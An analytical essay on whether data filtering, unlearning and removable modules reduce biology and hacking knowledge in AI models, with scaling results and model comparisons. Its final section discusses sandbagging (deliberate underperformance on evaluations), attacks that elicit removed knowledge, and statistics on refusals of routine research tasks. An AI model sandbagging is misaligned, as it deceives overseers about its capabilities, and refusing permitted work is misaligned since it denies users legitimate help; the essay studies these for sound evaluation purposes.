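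O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what developers of leading general-purpose models had disclosed about filtering data by mid-2025. None had explained precisely what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they judged the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author of the study, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns. Practical difficulties may also limit how much they filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality.

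Without a paired baseline, researchers can't tell from a released model's hazard score what its filter achieved. A low score for gpt-oss could come from the filter, the rest of its training text, or both. Researchers also can't always tell from the disclosures which models are untreated, which makes it harder to calculate the trend across untreated models alone. A vague statement about filtering could mean that the developer removed anything from a few web pages to most of the text on virology.

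O'Brien has also warned that companies may be overestimating how robust filtering is. He argues that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because people can still train the model further or put the missing information in the prompt, and aggressive filtering will become less effective as models grow more capable.

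## Do the reductions shrink or grow as models get larger?

*Deep Ignorance* can't show whether filtering will become less effective as models improve, because all of its models had 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien's worry that it will is plausible, because larger models generally learn more from each document. They might pick up a dangerous fact from the few pages a filter misses, or reconstruct it from permitted text. But filtering could also have a larger effect on a larger model. A small model learns little specialist virology even from unfiltered text, so filtering can't remove much, whereas a large model would have learned far more from the same papers.

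If *d* is negative in the equation for hazard scores, the reduction grows as models become more capable. There is very little evidence on this for unlearning. RMU removed slightly more biology knowledge from Yi-34B than from the smaller Zephyr-7B, but chance could explain the difference, and the two models come from different developers. Three groups published suitable experiments on filtering in 2026.

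### Filtering tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have too little knowledge of weapons for a reduction to be measurable, so the researchers instead tried to remove medical knowledge, which they defined to include virology, while keeping related subjects such as biology.

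A document filter keeps or discards each document whole. The document classifier flagged 18% of the documents in the training text, but only about half of the tokens in those were medical, so removing them also discards a lot of harmless text. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, so many of the documents the filter keeps still contain medical passages.

Token filtering marks individual medical tokens, and the model isn't trained to predict them. The milder version leaves these tokens in the model's input, while the stricter version, called token removal, replaces each one with a placeholder. At 521 million parameters, token filtering hurt performance in biology less than document filtering did for the same drop in medicine.

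The researchers measured that damage by each model's loss on medical papers:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A lower loss means better predictions. To make losses easier to interpret, they worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss as the filtered one:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

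At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave each model roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of its compute. That amount grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model √30, or 5.5, times smaller, with around 330 million parameters. For token removal, the slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with around 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the reported range, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending the baseline curve below the smallest model. It is best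 read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Loss also overstates the effect of token filtering, because this method directly stops the model from learning to produce medical words. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this and also gave their largest models exam questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exams, with no noticeable drop in scores in subjects outside biology and medicine. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one model trained with token filtering gave bullying and social media as the causes. The smaller models were too weak for the exams even without filtering, so the evidence that the effect grows with size comes only from loss.

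### Storing hazardous knowledge in removable modules

Filtering produces a model with one fixed set of knowledge, so a company that wanted to give approved virologists a fuller version would have to train it separately, at least in part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to produce both versions in a single training run. The research company AE Studio developed the method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), with Anthropic.

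GRAM adds small groups of extra neurons, called modules, to every layer of the model, with one module per layer for each sensitive subject. The rest of the model is the core. The part of each layer that GRAM changes then computes

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where *x* is the input and each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, but training mainly adjusts the module. Virology knowledge therefore builds up there, and the developer can later delete the module or leave it in for approved users. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible combinations.

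Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core as frozen whenever the model learns from sensitive text. In the experiments on real text, however, the core learned from about half of the sensitive text. Letting the core learn from more of it improves the model's general performance but leaves more sensitive knowledge in the model after deletion.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and also trained filtered models for comparison. About 1% of the training text came from four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They measured performance by the *compute ratio*, the fraction of its training run that the unfiltered baseline needed to reach the same loss as the model. A ratio of 0.5 means the model's loss equals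 the baseline's halfway through training.

| Parameters | Removed subjects, filtering | Removed subjects, GRAM | General text, filtering | General text, GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

GRAM's results were close to those of filtering. With both methods, larger models fell further behind their baselines on the removed subjects but stayed near them on general text. The last increase in size, from 2 billion to 5 billion parameters, widened the gap on the removed subjects very little. The team trained each of the two largest sizes only once, so the table can't show whether the effect is levelling off.

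Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from permitted text. As models and datasets grow, more of the baseline's improvement comes from learning the subject itself, and a filtered model doesn't get that part of the improvement.

These runs removed Lisp, nuclear physics and cybersecurity but kept virology, although the project's own summary describes the larger models as falling behind on virology. At 800 million parameters, GRAM's ratio varied widely between the removed subjects, from 0.07 for Lisp to 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Lisp therefore accounts for much of the apparent reduction, and the average could fall with size even if the cybersecurity ratio hardly changed.

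The compute ratio also can't be compared with the 30-fold or 7,000-fold slowdown, because Roland and colleagues compare each model with a partly trained baseline of the same size, while Rathi and Radford compare theirs with smaller, fully trained baselines.

All of GRAM's results come from next-token prediction. Nobody has shown that a model with a deleted module does worse on WMDP or on a practical task, or that the separation survives the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

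### Viral proteins

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change what a protein does. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) reports an experiment with models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, the team trained one model on the full collection of proteins and another on the same collection without viral proteins, which made up just under 1% of the total.

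The main test compared the models' predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect particular proteins. The team calculated the rank correlation for each set of measurements, or assay, then averaged the results separately over 31 viral and 186 non-viral assays. From the smallest model size to the largest, the average correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for filtered ones. On non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.232 for unfiltered models and 0.231 for filtered ones. Filtering therefore removed almost two-thirds of the benefit of scale on viral proteins and almost none of it on non-viral proteins.

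| Parameters | Change in viral mutation score due to filtering | Increase in loss on viral proteins due to filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.001 | 0.006 |
| 35 million | −0.002 | 0.019 |
| 150 million | −0.019 | 0.074 |
| 650 million | −0.068 | 0.125 |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | 0.173 |

For mutation scores, only the changes at the two largest sizes are statistically clear. The team trained each model once, so some of the variation between sizes could come from chance in training.

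Most of the effect comes from one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the mutation score by an average of 0.342 on the six retrovirus assays and 0.07 on the other 25, so those six account for about 53% of the total drop. Retroviruses also account for more than three-quarters of the increase in loss on viral proteins. The unfiltered models predicted this family best, so their scores on it had the furthest to fall. On the nine assays from the influenza family, the score fell by just 0.018, so a developer mainly worried about influenza would have gained very little from this filter.

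The experiment also gives some support to the worry about reconstruction. The team trained more models with a wider filter, which also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. At 3 billion parameters, the wider filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.259, compared with 0.173 for the narrower filter. Leaving the lookalikes in therefore cancelled a third of the wider filter's effect, compared with less than a tenth in the two smallest models. The lookalikes helped larger models more, but both filters still had a larger effect on larger models.

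Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model.

### Why the hazard score may still rise

In all three experiments, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as size increased. However, Roland and colleagues caution that their larger filtered models are still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones. The filtered protein models also improved by 0.071 on viral proteins as they grew.

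The slope is *b* for untreated models and *b* + *d* for treated ones. A negative *d* makes the treated models' slope flatter, but their score stops rising only if *d* is at least as large as *b* in magnitude. In the protein experiment, *d* cancelled about 64% of the slope (95% confidence interval roughly 40% to 87%).

The same is true of the slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured. Suppose that loss on the removed subject falls as a power of training compute *C*:

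unfiltered loss = A / C^α

filtered loss = B / C^β

Finding the compute at which the unfiltered model reaches the filtered model's loss gives

slowdown = (B/A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

The slowdown grows with compute whenever β is smaller than α, as Rathi and Radford found it to be. But the filtered model's loss also keeps falling as long as β is above zero. If β is half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times larger, but it also improves the filtered model enough that an unfiltered model needs ten times more compute than before to match it on the removed subject.

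In GRAM's comparison runs, the filtered 50-million-parameter model did as well on the removed subjects as a baseline of the same size trained on about 0.6 billion tokens. The filtered 5-billion-parameter model did as well as a 5-billion-parameter baseline trained on about 42 billion tokens. The larger model's compute ratio was lower, but its baseline was far stronger.

A developer deciding whether filtering is worthwhile should compare the filtered model's score with that of its paired baseline. Judging whether a model could help a novice make a weapon requires the filtered model's own score, because that danger doesn't depend on how an unfiltered model would have scored. A filter could keep one generation of models below a danger threshold but not the next, even if its effect grew.

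Training on permitted material can also raise ability in the removed subject. The protein team fine-tuned the largest model trained with the wider filter on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral assays that it had not trained on rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which still scored 0.091 higher.

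### How far the results extend

The largest models in these experiments have 1.8 billion, 3 billion and 5 billion parameters. Reflection AI's Beam has 501 billion, a hundred times as many as the largest GRAM model. Even a *Deep Ignorance* model took roughly ten times as much compute as GRAM's largest run. Rathi and Radford say the trend could reverse in sufficiently capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from a few samples that the filter misses. They call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters.

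Leaks may also be harder to prevent at that scale. Rathi and Radford labelled medical text with models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to do the labelling. Accurate labels matter because when the researchers deliberately added errors to good labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

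GRAM may cope better than filtering with missing labels. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text for a 400-million-parameter model. The compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.85 with the filter, which treated all unlabelled text as harmless, and 0.60 with GRAM. They think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. They ran this test at only one model size, so it doesn't show whether larger models make better use of leaked text.

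The growth that Rathi and Radford found when removing medicine may be larger than a developer would see when removing only the most dangerous parts of virology. Medicine is a broad field, so removing it takes out much of the material from which a model could reconstruct any one medical fact. Hazard knowledge is narrower, and developers want to keep the harmless material closely related to it.

It is also unclear whether filtering becomes harder to undo as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models recovered after further training that used a smaller share of their original training compute. RMU's protection weakened even faster with size. Roland and colleagues found that larger models recovered less, but their test used the same half-million tokens of sensitive text at every size. For each subject, that was about a fifth of what the smallest baseline had trained on and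 about 0.2% of what the largest had, so the test became much weaker as the models grew.

None of the three experiments tested a model that can reason at length or search for information. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token without reasoning first, so a model that could work out a missing fact over several pages of reasoning might still have a high loss on text that states the fact. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about reconstruction through reasoning or search, which seems the most likely kind in current systems.

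Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help if models could reason their way to the missing dangerous knowledge, because that reasoning would give a monitoring system more to detect. In a forum discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models could rederive what they lacked. Another participant made an argument similar to Rathi and Radford's, adding that an attacker would need more compute to feed a model large amounts of virology than to use a model that already has that knowledge. The monitoring argument doesn't apply to a model whose weights are public.

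## Can hacking skill be reduced as selectively as biological knowledge?

The clearest reductions so far come from biology, where much of the dangerous material consists of specialised facts. A model that has never read the papers on a particular virus mostly can't answer questions about what they contain. Hacking depends more on skill. An attacker looks for a weakness in a program (a vulnerability) and then develops a way to use it (an exploit) to make the program do something its owner never intended. If the program is new, no document explains how to attack it. The model has to read the code, guess where it might fail, test the guess and revise it, much as a programmer does when fixing an ordinary bug.

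A developer could therefore delete every text about hacking and still leave a model with most of what it needs to hack. Removing the rest might mean removing practice at debugging, which would ruin the model as a coding assistant. Hacking also depends on facts, such as the known weaknesses of common software, which should be about as easy to remove as facts about biological viruses. That fits the unlearning results, in which RMU brought scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions most of the way down to chance. But multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can attack a program it has never seen, and the models in those experiments were probably too weak to do so even before unlearning.

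In the GRAM experiments, deleting the sensitive modules hurt the model's predictions of cybersecurity text far less than its predictions of Lisp code, which was an early sign that cybersecurity might be hard to isolate. The model had probably learned much of what it needed for cybersecurity from other text.

### Moonshot's filtered model

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as an earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 500 times as many as the largest GRAM model.

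Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as post-training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company attributed this to security material in some of the reinforcement learning tasks and some of the general text used in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Because Moonshot planned to publish the weights, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

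The company then compared the filtered model with an unfiltered one that was otherwise trained the same way. The Russian news report *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the test, which Moonshot built and keeps private. Each task reproduces a real flaw in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program in an isolated environment.

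| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released build | 81.0% |

Without filtering, the new version would have gained 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 points over K3. Filtering reduced that gain by 90.5 − 81.0 = 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so the released model scores 47.7 points higher than K3. Someone who saw only the scores of K3 and the released model could not tell that Moonshot had tried to reduce anything.

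Allowing three attempts hides some of the reduction. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with success rate *p* on each attempt would solve this share of the tasks:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)³

The scores would then correspond to success rates of 12.6% for K3, 54.4% for the unfiltered build and 42.5% for the released one. On that scale, filtering removed 11.9 points of a 41.8-point gain, or 28%. This is only an illustration, because real tasks differ in difficulty, but it shows that the figure of "a sixth" depends on how the test counts success.

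A more serious problem is that the test may be very small. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Moonshot gave V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a score of 85.7%. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 7 for K3, 17 for the released build, 18 for V4.1-Flash and 19 for the unfiltered build. If the test has 21 tasks, the released build solved only two fewer than the unfiltered build, and two equally skilled models could easily differ by that much. The result would be compatible with anything from no effect to a fall of about 30 points. The scores would also fit a test of 42 or 63 tasks, but even with 63 the margin of error on the difference could be as large as 12 points. Chance is much less likely to explain the rise from K3 to either of the new builds.

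It is also hard to tell whether the reduction was selective. Moonshot says that general coding skills survived, and on its own test of long coding projects the released model scored 61.2%, against 55.95% for K3. But we would need to know whether the unfiltered build scored about the same as the released model, and Maier's summary doesn't give its score. If the unfiltered build scored 68%, for example, the filter did a lot of damage to ordinary programming as well as to hacking.

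TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that anyone could download the weights. Outside groups can therefore test the model, but by early December none seems to have published a test of its exploit skill.

### What outside tests found in the predecessor

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports outside tests of K3 by the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. The agencies also used ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that K3 scored 32% but produced no complete exploits on the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models completed an average of 20.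 The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, not what the public could get from them.

K3 did much better on general benchmarks. The Decoder, another news site, offered a possible explanation. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so those outputs would contain a lot of programming and very little exploit development. If K3 was trained on them, Anthropic's blocking in effect filtered K3's training data by accident, which would explain why K3 was good at programming but poor at exploits.

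That would be evidence that the two skills can be separated, but the separation disappeared in the next round of training. The released K3.1 Pro was trained further on general tasks, with no security material in the added stages, as far as Moonshot's filter worked. It still solved four-fifths of the company's exploit tasks, up from a third. According to Antipov, Moonshot believes that better programming, debugging and persistence over long tasks automatically improve hacking.

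### Anthropic's attempts with Opus

While training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic tried to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities (Quartz, 2026). The model scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary software engineering, up from 53.4% for the previous version, Opus 4.6 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*). The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, read the system card (the safety and testing document released with the model) and judged the model's cyber ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6.

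Better coding with no better hacking is consistent with a successful differential reduction. It could also have other causes, because the two versions differ in many ways and The Decoder reports no score for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the effort. Anthropic described the work as an experiment, which is weaker than saying it succeeded.

For its next models the company chose a simpler policy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* explains that it intentionally avoided training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 came out in July 2026, two months after Opus 4.8, and was much better at them anyway, which Anthropic attributes to general improvement. The table compares both with Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model at hacking, using results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards switched off. The last column shows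 how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had closed by Opus 5:

gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs in which the model found a weakness | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Complete exploits, same programs | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Complete exploits, Firefox browser (share of 250 trials) | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
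| Complete exploits, ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Simulated operations with many stages | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding weaknesses but was well behind at turning them into working exploits. This makes sense if finding weaknesses is close to ordinary debugging and developing exploits is a more specialized skill. Anthropic treats searching source code for bugs as part of normal software development.

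The comparison with Opus 4.8 suggests the opposite. Neither Opus model was deliberately trained on cyber tasks, yet the number of complete Firefox exploits, which take more specialised skill, rose from 22 to 131 out of 250 trials as general capability improved.

The gap with Mythos 5 was small in tests by the AI Security Institute, which had an early version of Opus 5 attack three simulated networks and found the two models about equally capable. Opus 5 completed one of the attacks in eight of ten attempts. On a network with some basic defences, it got one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The networks contained common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so a patient and competent agent could presumably complete much of an attack without exceptional skill at exploit development. The institute cautions that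 nobody was defending these networks. Still, holding back exploit skill alone might do little to reduce this kind of attack.

### Why Mythos 5 is the wrong baseline

It is tempting to treat the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as the effect of leaving out cyber training. thezvi partly does so in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, which attributes some of Opus 5's weakness at chaining exploits to that choice. The explanation is plausible, but the scores can't show how much of the gap it accounts for. In the terms of the earlier equation for hazard scores, and ignoring any change in the effect with capability, the difference between the two models is

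H(Opus 5) − H(Mythos 5) = b × (difference in capability) + effect of the training choice + difference in *e*

The equation has one measured number on the left and three unknown terms on the right. Mythos 5 is also stronger at biology research, which a lack of cyber training in Opus 5 wouldn't explain. But Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many general tests, so general capability seems unlikely to explain the whole gap in exploits. A proper baseline would be a second Opus 5 with the same pretraining and post-training plus a set of cyber tasks.

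The two Kimi builds are much closer to that standard because they share a base model and a recipe and differ, by design, in the security material. But with only one build of each kind, some of the difference between them could come from chance in training.

In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that, on almost all of its cyber tests, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5. The most capable models have therefore kept improving at hacking, but this result doesn't show what Mythos 5.1 could do if it had been trained on less security material.

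### Removing, not adding, and blocking

These companies did different things, though news coverage often describes them all as limiting their models' hacking abilities. Removing data takes away material a model would otherwise have learned from, while declining to add specialised training only withholds extra practice. A model without that specialised training can still learn about security from ordinary web pages and code, as Opus 5 evidently did.

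Moonshot's filter removed security text from mid-training, which is data filtering, and security tasks from reinforcement learning, which is closer to withholding practice. Working out how much each change contributed to the 9.5 points would require another build with only one of them.

Blocking requests doesn't change what a model can do. Anthropic screens traffic to Opus 5 with a detector that reads the model's internal activations, then passes suspicious exchanges to another AI model that decides whether to stop them. The system lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks requests to generate exploits. Approved security professionals can have some restrictions lifted. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Claude Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable 5 could score far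 lower on an exploit test run with the safeguards on.

Blocking may be the most useful of these measures for a company that runs its own models, because the company can make exceptions for defenders. It was less useful to Moonshot, which planned to publish the weights and can't screen requests to other people's copies. Further training might also undo Moonshot's filter, and Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard that would be.

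### Separable skill or mild measures?

The small effect of Moonshot's filter could mean that hacking skill is largely inseparable from programming, or that the filter was too mild to show what is possible. The second explanation is quite plausible. According to Park (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*, a Korean summary of the release, Moonshot started from the same base model as K3 and did no new pretraining, so whatever K3 had learned about security from its pretraining text was still there. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the filters covered every stage from the start of pretraining.

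AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Moonshot wasn't trying to remove the skill altogether, because it also wanted defenders to be able to use the model to check their own software. On Moonshot's test, the filtered model scored just below DeepSeek's open model, and the unfiltered one would have scored just above it. A small reduction may therefore have been enough to meet the company's aim.

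But the filter's mildness can't fully explain the result. Opus 5 and the released K3.1 Pro both became much better at exploits without targeted practice, so at least a large part of the skill comes with general training. Removing more text about security might not help, because the remaining skill may come mainly from debugging and long practice at solving problems.

The results suggest that exploit development is partly separable and that finding weaknesses is much less so. Kimi K3's poor exploit results and Opus 5's gap with Mythos 5 both support partial separation, but neither comes from a paired comparison, and the only paired comparison is too imprecise to settle the question. None of these results shows a selective reduction as clearly as the biology experiments did.

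A better experiment would filter security material from every stage of training, including pretraining. It would need several models of the same size, trained by the same recipe:

- a baseline with no filtering
- models with progressively stricter security filters
- a control that loses an equal amount of another programming specialism, such as computer graphics

The control matters because losing any large body of code might make a model a worse programmer, and therefore a worse hacker. Researchers would test every model on ordinary coding, debugging, finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. If hacking skill is separable from programming skill, stricter filters should keep lowering exploit scores while coding and debugging scores stay close to the baseline. If it isn't, exploit scores should either stay high under the strictest filter or fall only when debugging scores fall too.

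The tests would also have to be larger. Detecting a fall from 90.5% to 81.0% with reasonable reliability takes about 200 tasks per model. ExploitGym, a public benchmark that Anthropic used for Opus 5, would be large enough, with 869 tasks.

The main obstacle is the cost of training a fairly capable model several times. Small models can't develop exploits at all, so researchers can't use them to test whether a filter reduces that skill. Outside researchers could try a cheaper version with Kimi K3, whose weights are public, by giving one copy further reinforcement learning on general coding tasks and another copy the same training with security tasks mixed in. This would show how much hacking skill comes from general coding practice in the last stage of training, but not what a model could do if it had never read about security.

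## Which departures from the trend matter, and what can cause them?

Moonshot could compare its filtered model with an unfiltered build. Outsiders usually can't make such a comparison, because developers seldom publish an untreated version. They can still compare a model's hazard score with the score that the trend predicts from its capability. The gap between the two is the *residual*:

residual = H − (a + bC)

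*H* is the model's hazard score, *C* is its capability score, and *a* and *b* describe the trend among untreated models. The residual is negative when the model's hazard score is lower than usual for its capability, and positive when it is higher. In the earlier equation for hazard scores, a treated model's residual equals g + dC + e, which combines the effect of the developer's measure with everything else that makes the model unusual.

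With a paired baseline, researchers can calculate a *paired residual*, which removes most of *e*:

paired residual = (H₁ − H₀) − b(C₁ − C₀)

The subscript 0 stands for the baseline and 1 for the treated model, and the second term is the change that the trend predicts.

### A worked example

The results that Li and colleagues first published for CUT, the forerunner of RMU, can serve as an example, with MMLU as the capability score. Before treatment, Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on WMDP biology and 58.5% on MMLU, and Yi-34B scored 76.3% and 72.9%. The slope of a line through the two models is

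b = (76.3 − 65.5) / (72.9 − 58.5) = 10.8 / 14.4 = 0.75

so each extra MMLU point goes with 0.75 extra points on biology. A line through two models is only an illustration, and a real estimate would need many more. The table applies it to CUT and to two older unlearning methods from the same experiment.

| Model and method | Change in MMLU | Predicted change in biology | Observed change in biology | Paired residual |
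|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | −1.5 | −1.1 | −36.2 | −35.1 |
| Yi-34B, CUT | −3.9 | −2.9 | −45.4 | −42.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | −17.0 | −12.8 | −10.3 | +2.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | −13.3 | −10.0 | −6.0 | +4.0 |

SSD and LLMU lowered the hazard score, but their residuals are positive because the models lost more general ability than the trend would predict from that drop.

The slope is only a rough estimate, but this hardly affects the results for CUT. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score so little that the slope would have to be about 24 to explain the whole fall in its biology score. The result for LLMU is much more sensitive to the slope, and its residual would be negative with any slope below 0.45.

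Without a paired baseline, we also need to know how far ordinary models stray from the line. If *r* is the ordinary correlation between capability and hazard score, then

spread of residuals = spread of hazard scores × √(1 − r²)

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose that *r* is 0.875, the same as the rank correlation for biosecurity, and that hazard scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The residuals then have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and roughly one untreated model in six would be at least ten points off the line. A ten-point residual in a single model is therefore weak evidence that its developer did anything about hazard knowledge.

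### Reasons for a low score

The knowledge may be missing because the developer filtered it out. But a model trained mostly on code and mathematics could also have a negative residual in biology, even if the developer didn't intend it. Telling these cases apart requires training records or a paired baseline.

If a model lacks the knowledge, its score should stay low when testers try other ways of eliciting it. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved questions in the prompt before each new one, and in a separate test searched automatically for prompt text that would draw out correct answers. Neither method raised the filtered models' scores much, especially on cloze questions, which don't show the options. An attack that altered the models' internal activations was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed on cloze questions. The researchers suspect that it worked through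 general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, in which case the higher score did not reflect hidden knowledge of biology.

Alternatively, the knowledge may still be in the weights but suppressed, so the model doesn't use it. Li and colleagues tested for this by running an automated search for text that would make Yi-34B answer one biology and one cybersecurity question. The original model gave the answers within 50 search steps. With CUT applied, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. This is encouraging, but it covers only two questions and one attack method. Further training is a stronger check, since even training on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*.

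Refusals can also lower a score, sometimes by a lot. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, separate classifiers blocked almost all biology queries. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model itself could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Vals AI, a company that tests models, had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer whatever Fable 5 refused. The combination scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to the company's page *Claude Fable 5* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score drops to 55.56% if refusals count as failures.

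Someone who compared the lower figure with the trend would find a large negative residual in a model that had lost no knowledge. The higher figure isn't a clean measure of Fable 5 either, because it includes another model's answers. Testers can avoid the confusion by reporting the two parts of the lower score separately:

score with refusals as failures = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions

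If Fable 5 was right on about 93% of the questions it answered, it must have refused about 40% of them.

The next version had the same problem. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that other models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in a benchmark called SRE Bench, and that counting those tasks as failures cut the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. Refusal rates also differ between models, and in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* they ranged from 7% to 74% on routine research tasks. In most set-ups, the majority of refusals came from the AI company's filters outside the model, so a ranking based on such tests would partly reflect those filters.

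WMDP users normally compare the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D, which avoids refusals. Outsiders often can't do this with closed models, so they depend on the developer to switch off the safeguards. For an open model, further training can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's gpt-oss mostly refused a biology test at first, but beat the expert baseline after such training.

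A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that testers could not reliably detect it, and that brief training on correct answers restored full scores but also raised the scores of some honest models. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that a small Llama model told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so a sandbagging model may not score below the 25% expected from guessing. Testers can look for this preference by shuffling the options. Anthropic's monitoring of its Mythos 5.1 model found no instances of sandbagging.

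Finally, the low score may be due to chance or to the limits of the scale. Near 25%, sampling error is about 2.4 points either way on the biology questions, and more on the smaller chemistry set. Guessing also yields about 25%, which limits how far a model's expected score can fall below the trend. If the trend predicts 30% for a weak model, removing all its hazard knowledge lowers its expected score by only five points.

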